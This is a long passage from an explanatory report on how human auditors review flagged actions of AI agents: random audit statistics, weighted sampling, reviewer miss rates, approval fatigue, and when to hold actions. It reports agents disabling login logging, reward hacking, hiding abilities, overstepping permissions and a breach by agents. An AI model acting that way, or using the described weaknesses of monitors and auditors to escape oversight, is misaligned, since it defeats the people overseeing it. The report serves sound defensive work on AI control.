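Audits also differ in how long they take. If one case takes five minutes and another two hours, the natural step is to rank cases by expected saving per hour. Black and colleagues tried the equivalent for tax audits. The IRS audits many people on low incomes by post, which is cheap, so a model that maximised the return on audit costs chose almost nobody else. They object that this is unfair to those taxpayers. At the software company, engineers might spend their days on quick checks of configuration files while nobody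 examined the agents' long and complicated work, where a serious problem could also be hardest to see. Reserving some hours for slow cases would prevent that, though the engineers would find a few fewer problems overall.

### What random audits measure

The company can't learn what its monitor misses from any of these rankings. To find out, people have to audit some unflagged actions, and the fairest way to choose them is at random.

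If the engineers spent all 500 audits on randomly chosen unflagged actions at a threshold of 60, they would find one harmful action about every 250 days. The audits would still be informative, because a long run of audits that finds no harm limits how common missed harm can be.

Suppose that a share *p* of unflagged actions is harmful and that auditors recognise every harmful action they see. The chance that one random audit finds nothing is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them in a row find nothing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get a 95 percent confidence limit, the company looks for the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance:

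(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean audits, the company can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 in 100. To lower that limit to 1 in 10,000, it needs 30,000.

Medical researchers use the rule when a trial turns up no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining such trials, advises them to check how thoroughly each trial looked for side effects. Audits need the same check because auditors can miss harmful actions. If they recognise only 80 percent of them, the limit rises to 3.75/*n*, and the company needs 37,500 clean audits for the same assurance. The correction can be large. GAO reports that when the IRS adjusts the results of its random audits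 for what examiners missed, its estimate of tax lost through individuals' underreporting rises from $145 billion to $278 billion.

The 30,000 audits would use up the entire budget for 60 days and cost $1.5 million. With about 99,000 unflagged actions a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would still allow about ten missed harmful actions daily, on top of the nine that the monitor flags. The company could therefore conclude only that the monitor probably catches more than 48 percent of harmful actions. The calculation also assumes that the rate stayed the same throughout, which is doubtful if the company replaced its agents' underlying model halfway through.

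Random audits are much better at revealing a large failure. At a threshold of 70, the company expects the monitor to miss three harmful actions a day. Suppose it has a blind spot and actually misses 30. If the engineers used their 93 spare audits on random unflagged actions, they would find the first missed harmful action in about six weeks on average. Auditing the actions with the next-highest scores instead would catch about one harmful action every four days, or about ten over the six weeks. Once the engineers had repaired the blind spot, they could make up for that loss within days. If there is no blind spot, the random audits only provide reassurance, and the company has to decide how many audits to use for that.

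### Sampling unevenly and correcting with weights

The engineers can get more information from the same number of audits by auditing suspicious actions more often than others and then weighting the results to correct for the difference. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a survey of security flaws in 31,132 add-ons for AI agents, used a sample weighted in this way. Only 11.5 percent of the add-ons came with scripts, but the researchers made them 40 percent of the sample to have enough to study. To estimate rates for the whole population, they then counted each add-on with a script as 0.29 of a case (0.115 ÷ 0.40) and each one without as 1.48 cases (0.885 ÷ 0.60).

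The software company could do the same with its unflagged actions. About 9 percent of them score between 40 and 60, and these contain 70 percent of the harmful actions that the monitor misses at a threshold of 60. If half of the random audits went to that band, each audited action in it would count as 0.18 actions and each one below it as 1.82. A sample of 30,000 actions would contain 1.2 harmful ones on average, four times as many as an even sample of the same size.

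The estimate of how much the monitor misses improves less than that, becoming about as precise as one from 45,000 evenly spread audits. A harmful action from the bottom of the range counts ten times as much as one from the band above, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the engineers happen to find one there.

Uneven sampling can give a weaker guarantee than even sampling when the engineers find nothing, because only 15,000 of the audits cover actions scored below 40. If the monitor has a blind spot and all the missed harm is among those actions, finding nothing limits the overall rate to about 1 in 5,500, compared with 1 in 10,000 from an even sample. Uneven sampling helps to the extent that the monitor's scores are informative, which is part of what the random audits are meant to check.

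*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that has run daily at Pinterest for more than a year. It estimates the share of views on the site that go to content that breaks a given policy. The chance that the system selects an item is proportional to its number of views multiplied by a risk score plus a small constant. Dividing each result by the item's chance of selection corrects for this uneven sampling. The constant ensures that items with a risk score of zero can still be selected, since no weighting can correct for items that are never sampled. If the risk scores get worse, the estimate becomes less precise but remains correct on average.

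The same approach would suit the software company, with potential loss in place of views. However, Dobi and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on the score. In their simulations, moderate reliance produced more violations to study with little downside, but beyond a certain point the estimates became sharply worse because a few cases with huge weights dominated them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a related method to estimate how often a language model produces harmful text. A second model generates the samples, and the researchers reweight each one by how likely the original model was to produce it. This method also requires that anything the original model could write has some chance of appearing.

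Weights cannot correct wrong verdicts. At Pinterest a language model labels the sampled items, which made labelling more than ten times cheaper than human review. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if one item in a thousand breaks a policy, and the labeller wrongly condemns one innocent item in a thousand, about half of the recorded violations are false. When they know the labeller's error rates, they can correct for this:

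true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-positive rate)

The correction fails when harmful actions are much rarer than the reviewer's errors. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) had language models review records of agents' work. At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, the best models caught nearly all cases of reward hacking and about 80 percent of cases in which an agent hid its abilities. They conclude that such reviewers are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but unsuitable when it is important to catch nearly every case. That is reasonable for behaviour that appears in several percent of tasks. But if one action in 10,000 were harmful, the reviewer would flag about 5 percent of actions, almost the same as if none were, and a tiny error in its estimated false-positive rate would be larger than the rate of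 harm. The software company would still need people to confirm each apparent case of harm. A random sample should contain few enough for two engineers to examine them all.

### Tax audits that recover money and measure evasion

The IRS uses audits both to find people who owe tax and to estimate how much tax goes unpaid overall. It has traditionally used one set of audits for suspicious returns and a smaller random set for measurement. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) tested whether a single set could do both.

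The researchers used the results of random tax audits from 2006 to 2014 to represent the whole population. Each year, a selection method chose 600 tax returns from more than 10,000 and received the audit results a year later. They ran every method 20 times on different subsets of the data.

Adaptive Bin Sampling, the researchers' own method, starts with a model that predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would bring in. It sorts the returns into groups with similar predictions and draws a group at random, with better odds for groups with higher predictions. A setting controls how much better those odds are. The method then picks a return from that group at random, with equal odds for each. Because every return has a known chance of selection, the researchers can weight the results as Pinterest does.

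| How the method chose returns | Tax recovered | Average error of the estimate | Spread between runs | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest prediction first | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest prediction first, plus some random audits | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

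Adaptive Bin Sampling recovered more than three times as much unpaid tax as random audits. It recovered about 5 percent less than auditing the returns with the highest predictions first, a difference that could be due to chance. Its estimates of total unpaid tax were also correct on average, whereas estimates from the highest-prediction audits were off by an average of 16.4 percent. A model trained mainly on the returns it scored as most suspicious produces biased estimates for the rest.

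But an unbiased estimate is of limited use if it varies by 31 percent from run to run. Auditing the cases with the highest predictions plus some random ones, and using the model to estimate the total, gave a typical error of about 10 percent, counting both bias and variation. Henderson and colleagues reject this method for many public uses because agencies need unbiased estimates. A private company might reasonably prefer it, but the bias would not average out over the years as random variation does, and the company could not measure it without a separate set of random audits.

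The results also come from a setting where wrongdoing, or at least error, is common. Nearly half of the random audits found errors of at least $200. If only one return in 10,000 had been wrong, 600 audits a year would have provided almost no information about the total under any method. The software company can also give every action a known chance of audit, but it should not expect similar precision.

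Audits done for measurement are also easy to cut when money is short. According to GAO's 2024 report *Tax Gap*, the IRS selected about 45,000 returns for research audits for the 2001 tax year and 4,000 for 2021. It chose 1,500 of those 4,000 at random within groups to measure evasion, and the other 2,500 because they were likely to lead to a large change in tax. IRS officials told GAO that the smaller sample would make the overall estimate less certain. Estimates for smaller categories lose even more precision. The research audits used to include more than 2,500 claimants of one tax credit for people on low incomes, and they now include fewer than 500. A company that judges its auditors by how many problems they find will face the same pressure to cut random audits, because they will look like wasted time.

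### What monitoring and investigation cost in practice

The $50 price of an audit excludes the cost of running the monitor. At OpenAI, monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as the work it monitors, though this varies substantially between kinds of work. The company's cheapest classifiers run on every token (a word or part of a word) that the model generates, so their cost grows with the agents' total output, whether or not it is suspicious. The Next Web noted that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total computing it monitors. If the share were half, monitoring would add about 10 percent to the total computing bill.

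For the software company, human audits would probably cost more than computing. If its agents' computing costs 10 cents an action, or $10,000 a day, monitoring at OpenAI's rate adds $2,000, while the 500 audits cost $25,000. Computing would make up a larger share of the cost for a company whose agents use far more of it for each flag they raise.

An investigation after a serious incident is much larger than a routine audit. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, many of them several million tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used. The investigators used AI agents for most of the reading and spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits over six days, or about $300 per transcript.

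People could not have read the transcripts themselves in any reasonable time. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even at only a million tokens each, the transcripts would have taken one full-time reader more than 30 years. The AI agents that read them wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which METR found hard to spot-check because both the analysis and the underlying records were difficult to interpret. At the same speed, an engineer with 15 minutes for an audit can read fewer than 4,000 words, so the monitor has to identify the relevant passages.

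## What human auditors do, and how often they miss things

An engineer who reviews a flagged action works from a case file, which holds the material the company has gathered about that action. In 15 minutes, the engineer has little time to look for anything missing from the file.

### One audit from start to finish

For the edit that would have stopped the security log from recording failed logins, the case file should contain the user's request, the agent's permissions, the commands it ran and their results, and the proposed change next to the original file. It should also include the monitor's score and a sentence on what looked suspicious. Bengio and colleagues describe one proposed standard, the Minimal Explanation Packet, which combines a summary of the agent's plan, a record of each tool's inputs and outputs, and indicators of whether the agent complied with policy.

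Most of this material comes from the harness, the software that runs a model as an agent and passes its commands to tools. In comments to the US standards body NIST, Anthropic (2026) calls the harness the natural place for logs and transcripts because every action goes through it. The file can also include the agent's written reasoning, but that reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its decision. The engineer should treat the reasoning as the agent's account of events and rely on the log to establish what happened.

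The engineer starts with what the agent did, then asks whether the task called for it and whether the permissions allowed it. An agent can stay within its permissions and still do something nobody wanted. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user who wants to delete one person's emails from the last month tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from that person, and the agent deletes both sets. In another, an agent with no access to the personnel system works out people's salaries from budgets, offer letters and public information, all of which it was allowed to read. Anthropic points out that whether such a workaround is resourceful or unwanted often depends on context the agent can't see. A human auditor can ask the user for that context, which is a good reason to have a person do the audit.

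The last check is what the action would have changed and whether anyone could undo it. Then the engineer gives a verdict, for which four options are enough:

- **Harmless:** the company would accept the action if it knew all the facts.
- **Mistake:** the action does damage, but a misreading of the request or a plain error explains it, as with the emails.
- **Violation:** the agent crossed a limit that its instructions or permissions had made clear.
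- **Unclear:** the file does not settle the question.

Whether an action is a mistake or a violation depends on what the company had told the agent. The engineer rarely has the evidence to establish a motive.

Reaching a verdict on an action is also different from deciding what to do about it. LangChain's software for building agents lets a reviewer approve, edit or reject each use of a tool. The engineer edited the login agent's work by keeping three of its files and reverting the fourth.

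"Unclear" is useful because an action can be probably harmless and still too risky to allow. If blocking a harmless action costs the company $1,000 in delayed work and allowing a harmful one costs $100,000, the company should block anything with more than about a 1 percent chance of being harmful. An engineer who clears whatever seems more likely harmless than not would allow actions that seem to have almost a 50 percent chance of being harmful.

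A second person should review a case if it is unclear, if a wrong verdict would be very harmful, or if the auditor wrote the request that the agent was carrying out. Confident errors will still get through, because an auditor who is sure that a harmful action is harmless has no reason to ask for a second review.

### How many flaws reviewers find in code

Software developers do something close to an audit when they review code for security flaws. In one experiment, described in a research paper on HackerNoon, researchers planted flaws in a web application called Anchor CMS and hired 30 developers to review the code by hand. It had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types, and no developer found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, which suggests that reviewers differed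 partly in how readily they reported flaws. According to the same paper, studies of code review in real projects also found that developers recognise certain kinds of flaw but are not very effective overall.

These developers knew that they were looking for security flaws, and the application was small and had several, whereas the behaviour an auditor reviews is usually harmless. But nobody told the developers where to look, while a monitor's flag shows an auditor where to start.

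A newer experiment tested how much such a warning helps. Developers reviewed code that failed to check its input properly, a flaw that attackers often exploit. Many of those who missed the flaw found it after the researchers told them it was there, but 60 participants still could not. Developers also did better when a possible attack was easy to see in the code. A monitor that explains why it flagged something ("this edit stops the log from recording failed logins") should therefore help more than one that only gives a score of 83. However, the experiment makes audits look more effective than they are, because the researchers' warning was true, while about 99 percent of the software company's flags are false.

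### Why people miss what they rarely see

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare than when it is common, even if they can look for as long as they like. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In an artificial baggage-screening task, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that the miss rate was four times as high when 1 percent of bags contained a target as when 50 percent did, as Chen and Howe (2016) recount in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

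How often people miss a target depends partly on how rare that kind of target is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes results from Airport Scanner, a game in which players search luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, a group that included 30 of the 78 kinds. If 1 percent of the behaviour flagged at the company is harmful, any particular kind of harm, such as tampering with a log, will be rarer still.

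Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists, who have more at stake than game players, during their ordinary work. Over nine months they slipped 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into a hospital's screening queue. They added the test cases slowly, so that the share of all scans in the queue that showed cancer rose only from 0.3 percent to about 1 percent. Fourteen radiologists read the queue, each seeing about eight test cases, and none reported noticing one. Nine months after that ended, six of the same radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single session, where half the scans showed cancer.

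The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the ordinary queue and 12 percent of the same cancers in the session. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the queue were found by all six readers in the session, so those seven were visible enough to detect. The session was also a laboratory exercise, so the rarity of cancer was not the only difference between the two settings. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the gap, because the radiologists should have tried harder when they believed the patients were real.

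About nine of the 1,009 actions flagged each day at the company are harmful, almost the same proportion as in the hospital's queue. If auditors miss 30 percent of the harmful actions instead of the 20 percent assumed so far, they find 6.3 a day instead of 7.2. In the two-stage cascade, about 8 percent of flagged actions are harmful, so cutting false alarms may make auditors more accurate as well as save them time.

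Random audits of unflagged actions have the opposite problem, because only about one in 99,000 of those actions is harmful. If auditors recognised only 27 percent of harmful actions, as players did with the rarest items in the game, 30,000 audits that found no harm would put an upper bound of about 1 in 2,700 on the rate of missed harm. With perfect auditors, the bound would be 1 in 10,000.

The exact percentages are unlikely to apply to auditors, because a radiologist searches an image for a shape, while an auditor reads text and reasons about what an action would do. If the monitor highlights the right passage, much of the searching is done before the audit begins. But people are also less willing to call an ambiguous case a target when targets are rare, and highlighting does not prevent that. Evans and colleagues think this caution is usually sensible, since an ambiguous case is then probably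 not a target. It is less sensible when a miss does a hundred times as much harm as a false alarm.

Auditors also raise false alarms. In the ordinary queue, radiologists called for further tests on 20 percent of the inserted scans that showed no cancer. If the company's auditors wrongly judged 20 percent of the harmless flagged actions to be harmful, they would block about 200 harmless actions a day while stopping six or seven harmful ones. A hospital can identify false alarms with more tests, and the company would need some equivalent.

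### Long watches and trust in machines

People can also miss things because they have been watching for too long. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) reports on experiments that simulated surveillance with several video cameras. When only two threats occurred in two hours, participants failed to detect them correctly about 45 percent of the time. The threats were rare and the watch was long, so we can't tell how much of the failure came from tiredness.

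The result applies most directly to live supervision, where a person watches an agent work and something important may appear only briefly. In an audit, the file stays on the screen until the engineer reaches a verdict. Auditors can still get tired over a day of nearly identical files, but they can reread a file.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's judgement even when there are grounds to doubt it. As Anthropic notes in its comments, NIST's guidance on generative AI lists this alongside the opposite fault, algorithmic aversion, which is unwarranted distrust of a machine's recommendations. Auditors are at risk of both, because they learn to discount a monitor that raises a thousand false alarms a day, and they may be inclined to accept a fluent AI-written explanation of why an action was harmless.

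Evans and colleagues tested radiologists who had software that marks suspicious areas on a scan, and the radiologists still missed 30 percent of the cancers. The experiment did not compare readers with and without the software, so it can't show whether the marks helped or drew attention away from cancers the software had missed. A company can test this on its own auditors by giving some of them known cases with the monitor's score and others the same cases without it.

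### Approval fatigue

Many people who use coding agents do a much quicker version of an audit all day. The agent stops to ask whether it may run a command, and the user clicks to approve. Approval fatigue sets in when users get so used to these requests that they approve them without reading.

In January 2026 NIST asked for advice on securing AI agents, to inform voluntary guidelines. Bengio and colleagues cite the replies of three companies. Anthropic and Perplexity, whose agents have millions of users according to *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), name approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Microsoft argues that people should review only actions that are uncertain or have a higher impact. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists human oversight that varies with risk among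 the most repeated requests. All three companies sell agents and would benefit from interrupting their customers less, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a measurement would be.

The most quoted measurement is how often users approve an agent's requests. Two commentaries on Anthropic's data put this rate at 97 percent (*Starting from a 97% Approval Rate*, 2026) and 93 percent (Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*). Neither figure shows that users had stopped reading, because a careful user would also approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were fine. To tell careful approval from careless approval, a test has to include requests that users should refuse.

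Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports what users do as they gain experience with its coding agent, Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40 percent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5 percent to about 9 percent. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

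Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approval to supervision, but users interrupted mostly for practical reasons. In 32 percent of cases the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures don't measure how many harmful actions users stopped or let through. They also come from one company's product, and Claude classified the interruptions because privacy limits prevented the researchers from reading the conversations.

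Humans were also less involved in more complex tasks. On Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build their own agents, 87 percent of tool uses in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 percent in highly complex ones.

A professional auditor is in a better position than these users because auditing is the auditor's job, whereas an approval request interrupts a user who wants the task finished. An auditor who spends 15 minutes on each case sees 32 in an eight-hour day, while an agent may take hundreds of actions in one session. But an auditor who has just judged a hundred cases in a row harmless is under similar pressure to stop reading closely.

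Anthropic's comments to NIST suggest having people review an agent's plan before it starts, and having the agent flag when it is uncertain or about to do something irreversible. Both measures put human attention where it is more useful, but plan review works only while plans are short enough to read, and an agent can flag only what it recognises as risky.

### Seeded cases, rest and rotation

Weapons are rare in travellers' bags, so airports show screeners fake ones. Threat Image Projection, which many countries require, inserts an image of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a real traveller's bag. Screeners who spot it get immediate feedback, and those whose monthly results fall below a standard have to retrain. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seeded cases like these also help people find real targets.

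Researchers had students search screens for a letter T among similar shapes. In one version, 10 percent of 250 screens contained a T, and the researchers mixed in 50 more screens that always did, each followed by feedback. With the added screens, students found more of the T's on the original 250, with no significant increase in false alarms. In a later version with two possible targets, adding such screens raised the share of targets that students found from 68.0 to 75.6 percent. Eye tracking showed that students were more likely to look at the target, but no more likely to recognise it once they had.

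Seeded cases helped only with the kinds of target that the researchers had seeded. When every seeded case contained a T, students got no better at finding an O. Chen and Howe recount a similar result from Wolfe and colleagues, in which showing people a water bottle on 44 percent of trials did not help them find a gun that appeared on 1 percent. A company that seeds only cases of log tampering should not expect its auditors to get better at noticing leaks of customer data.

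The evidence on false alarms is mixed. Chen and Howe had volunteers look for a target that appeared in 4 percent of images, and added enough seeded images to raise the share to 44 percent. They compared this with having two people read every image. In their more realistic experiment, which used blurred ovals that resembled tumours, the seeded group found more targets but raised more false alarms. Chen and Howe concluded that the method was unlikely to improve on double reading and did not recommend a clinical trial. Seeding also slowed people down in the first experiment, which used letters. Volunteers took 22.8 seconds to declare an image clear, compared with 13.5 seconds with double reading.

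At a threshold of 70, the software company's engineers audit 407 flags, of which seven are harmful, and have 93 audits to spare. Using the spare audits for seeded cases would raise the share of harmful cases in their work from 1.7 percent to 20 percent. If their catch rate then rose by 7.6 percentage points, as in the student experiment, they would find one more harmful action every two days. Auditing the 93 next-highest flags instead would find one more every four days. The gain from seeding depends on whether engineers reading logs respond as students looking for letters did. The company can check this by comparing weeks with and without seeded cases. Seeded cases would also help it measure how well the whole arrangement works.

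Seeded test cases have to look real but have no real consequences. Evans and colleagues gave their test mammograms invented names and record numbers, and revealed that a case was a test only when a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report. An auditor who reports a seeded action as misbehaviour should likewise get a message saying it was a test before they shut down an innocent agent.

Other remedies have been less effective. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, and according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased the detection of rare targets. It also raised false alarms. Making people respond more slowly was one of the remedies that failed.

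That is a reason to expect only modest benefits from capping workload. If each auditor did 24 cases a day instead of 32, the company would need 21 auditors instead of 16 for its 500 daily audits. The extra five minutes per case would help an auditor who had been skipping parts of the file, but not one who had read all of it and expected it to be harmless.

Rotating people between auditing and other work reduces tiredness and boredom, but it gives each person less practice. If 32 full-time auditors share the 1,009 flags, each sees a harmful action about every three and a half working days. If 128 engineers take turns, each auditing one working day in four, each sees one about every 14 working days. That is long enough to forget what the last one looked like, so rotation works better with seeded cases, which keep auditors familiar with harmful actions.

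### When a second auditor helps

Breast Screen Victoria, an Australian screening service, has two radiologists read each mammogram separately, and a third decides when they disagree. The second reader adds less if both readers tend to miss the same cancers.

If two auditors each miss 20 percent of harmful actions and their errors are independent, both will miss 4 percent of those actions (0.2 × 0.2). If they always miss the same actions, the second audit catches nothing new and the miss rate stays at 20 percent.

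Two auditors can miss the same harmful actions even if they never speak to each other, because some actions are harder to recognise than others. Suppose that each auditor misses 5 percent of the easy cases, which make up four fifths of harmful actions, and 80 percent of the hard cases, which make up the rest. Each auditor then misses 20 percent overall (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.8). But 13 percent of harmful actions get past both auditors (0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8²), more than three times the 4 percent that would if their errors were independent.

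The rule for combining auditors' verdicts matters too. This table assumes that each auditor also wrongly judges 5 percent of harmless actions to be harmful, and that those errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions missed, independent errors | Harmful actions missed, easy and hard cases | Harmless actions condemned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Two auditors, either can condemn | 4% | 13% | 9.8% |
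| Two auditors, a third settles disagreements | 10.4% | 18.5% | 0.7% |

The third auditor mainly keeps harmless actions from being judged harmful. Among the company's roughly 1,000 false alarms a day, these mistakes would fall from about 50 to about seven. On hard cases, however, a third auditor usually sides with whoever missed the problem, which removes almost all the benefit of the second audit.

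Experiments on double reading have had mixed results. Wolfe and colleagues found that if one searcher misses a rare target, the other tends to miss it too. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which a second reader reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it did not. Targets are equally rare for both readers, which is one reason they may miss the same ones.

A second audit is most useful if it is done differently from the first. The second engineer should not see the first verdict, and could start from the raw log if the first engineer started from the monitor's explanation. The two could also come from different teams, since someone from the database team may notice a problem that two web developers would both miss.

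Auditing every "harmless" verdict a second time would address confident errors, but it may not be worth the money. Of roughly 1,000 such verdicts a day, about 1.8 are for harmful actions. A second audit averts $144 of losses on average if the auditors' errors are independent, but only $63 with the mix of easy and hard cases, because the second auditor then catches 35 percent of the harmful actions the first one missed. Each audit costs about $100 in total, $50 for the audit itself and about $50 from wrongly blocking 5 percent of harmless actions. The company would therefore do better to reserve second audits for actions that could cause unusually large losses, plus a small random sample to find out how often its auditors miss the same things.

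### What AI-written summaries save

A 20,000-word log takes 80 minutes to read, longer than a 15-minute audit allows. If an AI system writes a 500-word summary and points to the 2,000 words that matter most, the engineer can read both in ten minutes and has five left to think.

The engineer saves time by not reading the other 18,000 words, and so depends on the summary to include everything important. A false statement in the summary is fairly easy to catch if it comes with a reference to the log, but an omission is much harder to notice because nothing in the summary shows that anything is missing.

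Suppose the summary leaves out the decisive fact in 5 percent of harmful cases, and auditors never recover it. One auditor then misses 24 percent of harmful actions instead of 20. Two auditors with otherwise independent errors miss 8.8 percent instead of 4, because they both read the same summary. More than half of the misses that remain with two auditors are due to the summary's omissions.

The agent under audit should not write the summary, because an agent that misunderstood its task is likely to describe the result as a success. A separate model is better, but it can miss the same problems. Bengio and colleagues cite a warning from Google DeepMind that attackers may use benign-looking summaries to exploit reviewers' automation bias.

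A few habits can make engineers less dependent on the summaries. The summary can quote the log with line references and leave the verdict to the engineer. The engineer can look at the flagged action and form a first impression before reading the summary. The company can also have engineers read the whole log in one audit out of 50, and only this habit can reveal what the summaries leave out. With 500 audits a day, it takes about 13 hours a day, roughly a tenth of the auditors' time.

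## When an audit happens and what follows it

A control protocol has to specify how people audit a flagged action, whether the action goes ahead before the audit, and what happens to the agent in the meantime.

### Holding an action or auditing it afterwards

Holding an action makes the agent wait, but a later audit can prevent only harm that has not happened yet or that the company can undo. Since the audit itself costs the same either way, the company should hold an action if

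probability of harm × auditor's catch rate × loss that a later audit could not prevent > cost of the delay

Suppose a verdict takes an hour and an idle agent costs the software company $100 an hour in delayed work. As before, a flagged action has a 1 in 112 chance of being harmful, and auditors recognise 80 percent of harmful actions.

| Flagged action | Loss that an audit an hour later could not prevent | Average gain from holding | Cost of holding |
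|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a separate copy of the code | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| Changing the live site's logging settings | $10,000 | $71 | $100 |
| Sending customer records outside the company | $100,000 | $714 | $100 |

Only the third action is worth holding for an audit, because its harm is immediate and permanent. The logging change causes an assumed $10,000 of damage an hour, so auditing it an hour later would still prevent most of the damage.

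Slow audits weaken the case for holding even the third action. If a verdict took seven hours, the delay would cost $700 and use up nearly all the gain. The cost of delay varies widely between tasks. An agent repairing a broken payment system may do more harm by waiting than by making a mistake.

Sometimes the company can delay an action's effect so that an engineer can review it while the agent keeps working. For example, it can hold outgoing emails in a queue for an hour or move deleted files to a recycle bin for 30 days. This doesn't help once something is public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) mentions a result that one of its models posted on a public site. OpenAI withdrew the post quickly, but other people had already seen it and used the method in their own work.

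### Why a company may hold only a few kinds of action

Holding all 1,009 of the day's flagged actions for an hour each would cost the software company about $100,000. Claude Code originally went further and asked for approval before every command and file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that users therefore couldn't start a large task and walk away.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code on several of its plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that checks each action, blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, and allows the rest. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval each time.

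Anthropic also tested how often people refuse dangerous commands, which a 97 percent approval rate cannot show. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6 percent of the testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

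The testers were working on a made-up project, so they had less to lose than someone whose own files were at risk. They were also users in the middle of a task, so we can infer little from their 86 percent miss rate about how an auditor with a case file and 15 minutes would do. But the rate is strong evidence against protecting a system by asking busy people to approve everything. The comparison with the classifier is less complete because Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the study.

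Anthropic also scored the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, giving heavy weight to whether the harm could be reversed. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7 and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Harm of 7 or more that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The same problem affects Anthropic's finding that business customers who adopted the classifier submit about 25 percent more code changes, which otherwise hints at how much constant approval slows work.

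People seem to pay more attention when there is more to decide. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual requests, though plans may need changing more often. For high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, Anthropic still recommends that users review the actions themselves.

### How long a verdict takes

Even if the company holds very few kinds of action, those actions may have to queue. Suppose one reviewer approves or rejects held actions and can settle 25 an hour, an average of 2.4 minutes each. (These are quick approvals, not 15-minute audits.) If actions arrive at random and the time each one needs also varies at random, the average time from arrival to verdict is

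average time = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

With 20 arrivals an hour, this gives a fifth of an hour, or 12 minutes. With 24, it gives a full hour.

To see why, write *W* for the average time to a verdict, *L* for the average number of cases in the system, λ for arrivals per hour and μ for capacity. On average, a new case has *L* cases ahead of it, and each case, including the new one, takes 1/μ hours, so *W* = (*L* + 1)/μ. The average number of cases in the system also equals the arrival rate times the average time each case stays, so *L* = λ*W*. Substituting this into the first equation gives *W* = 1/(μ − λ).

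| Arrivals an hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a verdict | Verdicts that take over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 60% | 6 minutes | 0.7% |
| 20 | 80% | 12 minutes | 8% |
| 23 | 92% | 30 minutes | 37% |
| 24 | 96% | 60 minutes | 61% |

At 25 arrivals or more, the queue keeps growing. The wait stays short when the reviewer is idle for a fifth of the day, so a manager who fills that time with more work would lengthen it. The last column matters under a rule like OpenAI's, which gives staff 30 minutes to show that a serious alert is false. A team that took 12 minutes on average would still miss that deadline on one in 12 alerts.

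Real queues can be worse than the formula predicts because flags come in bursts. An agent that repeats one odd step in a hundred files may raise a hundred flags within minutes. An engineer can judge these flags together if they really are the same.

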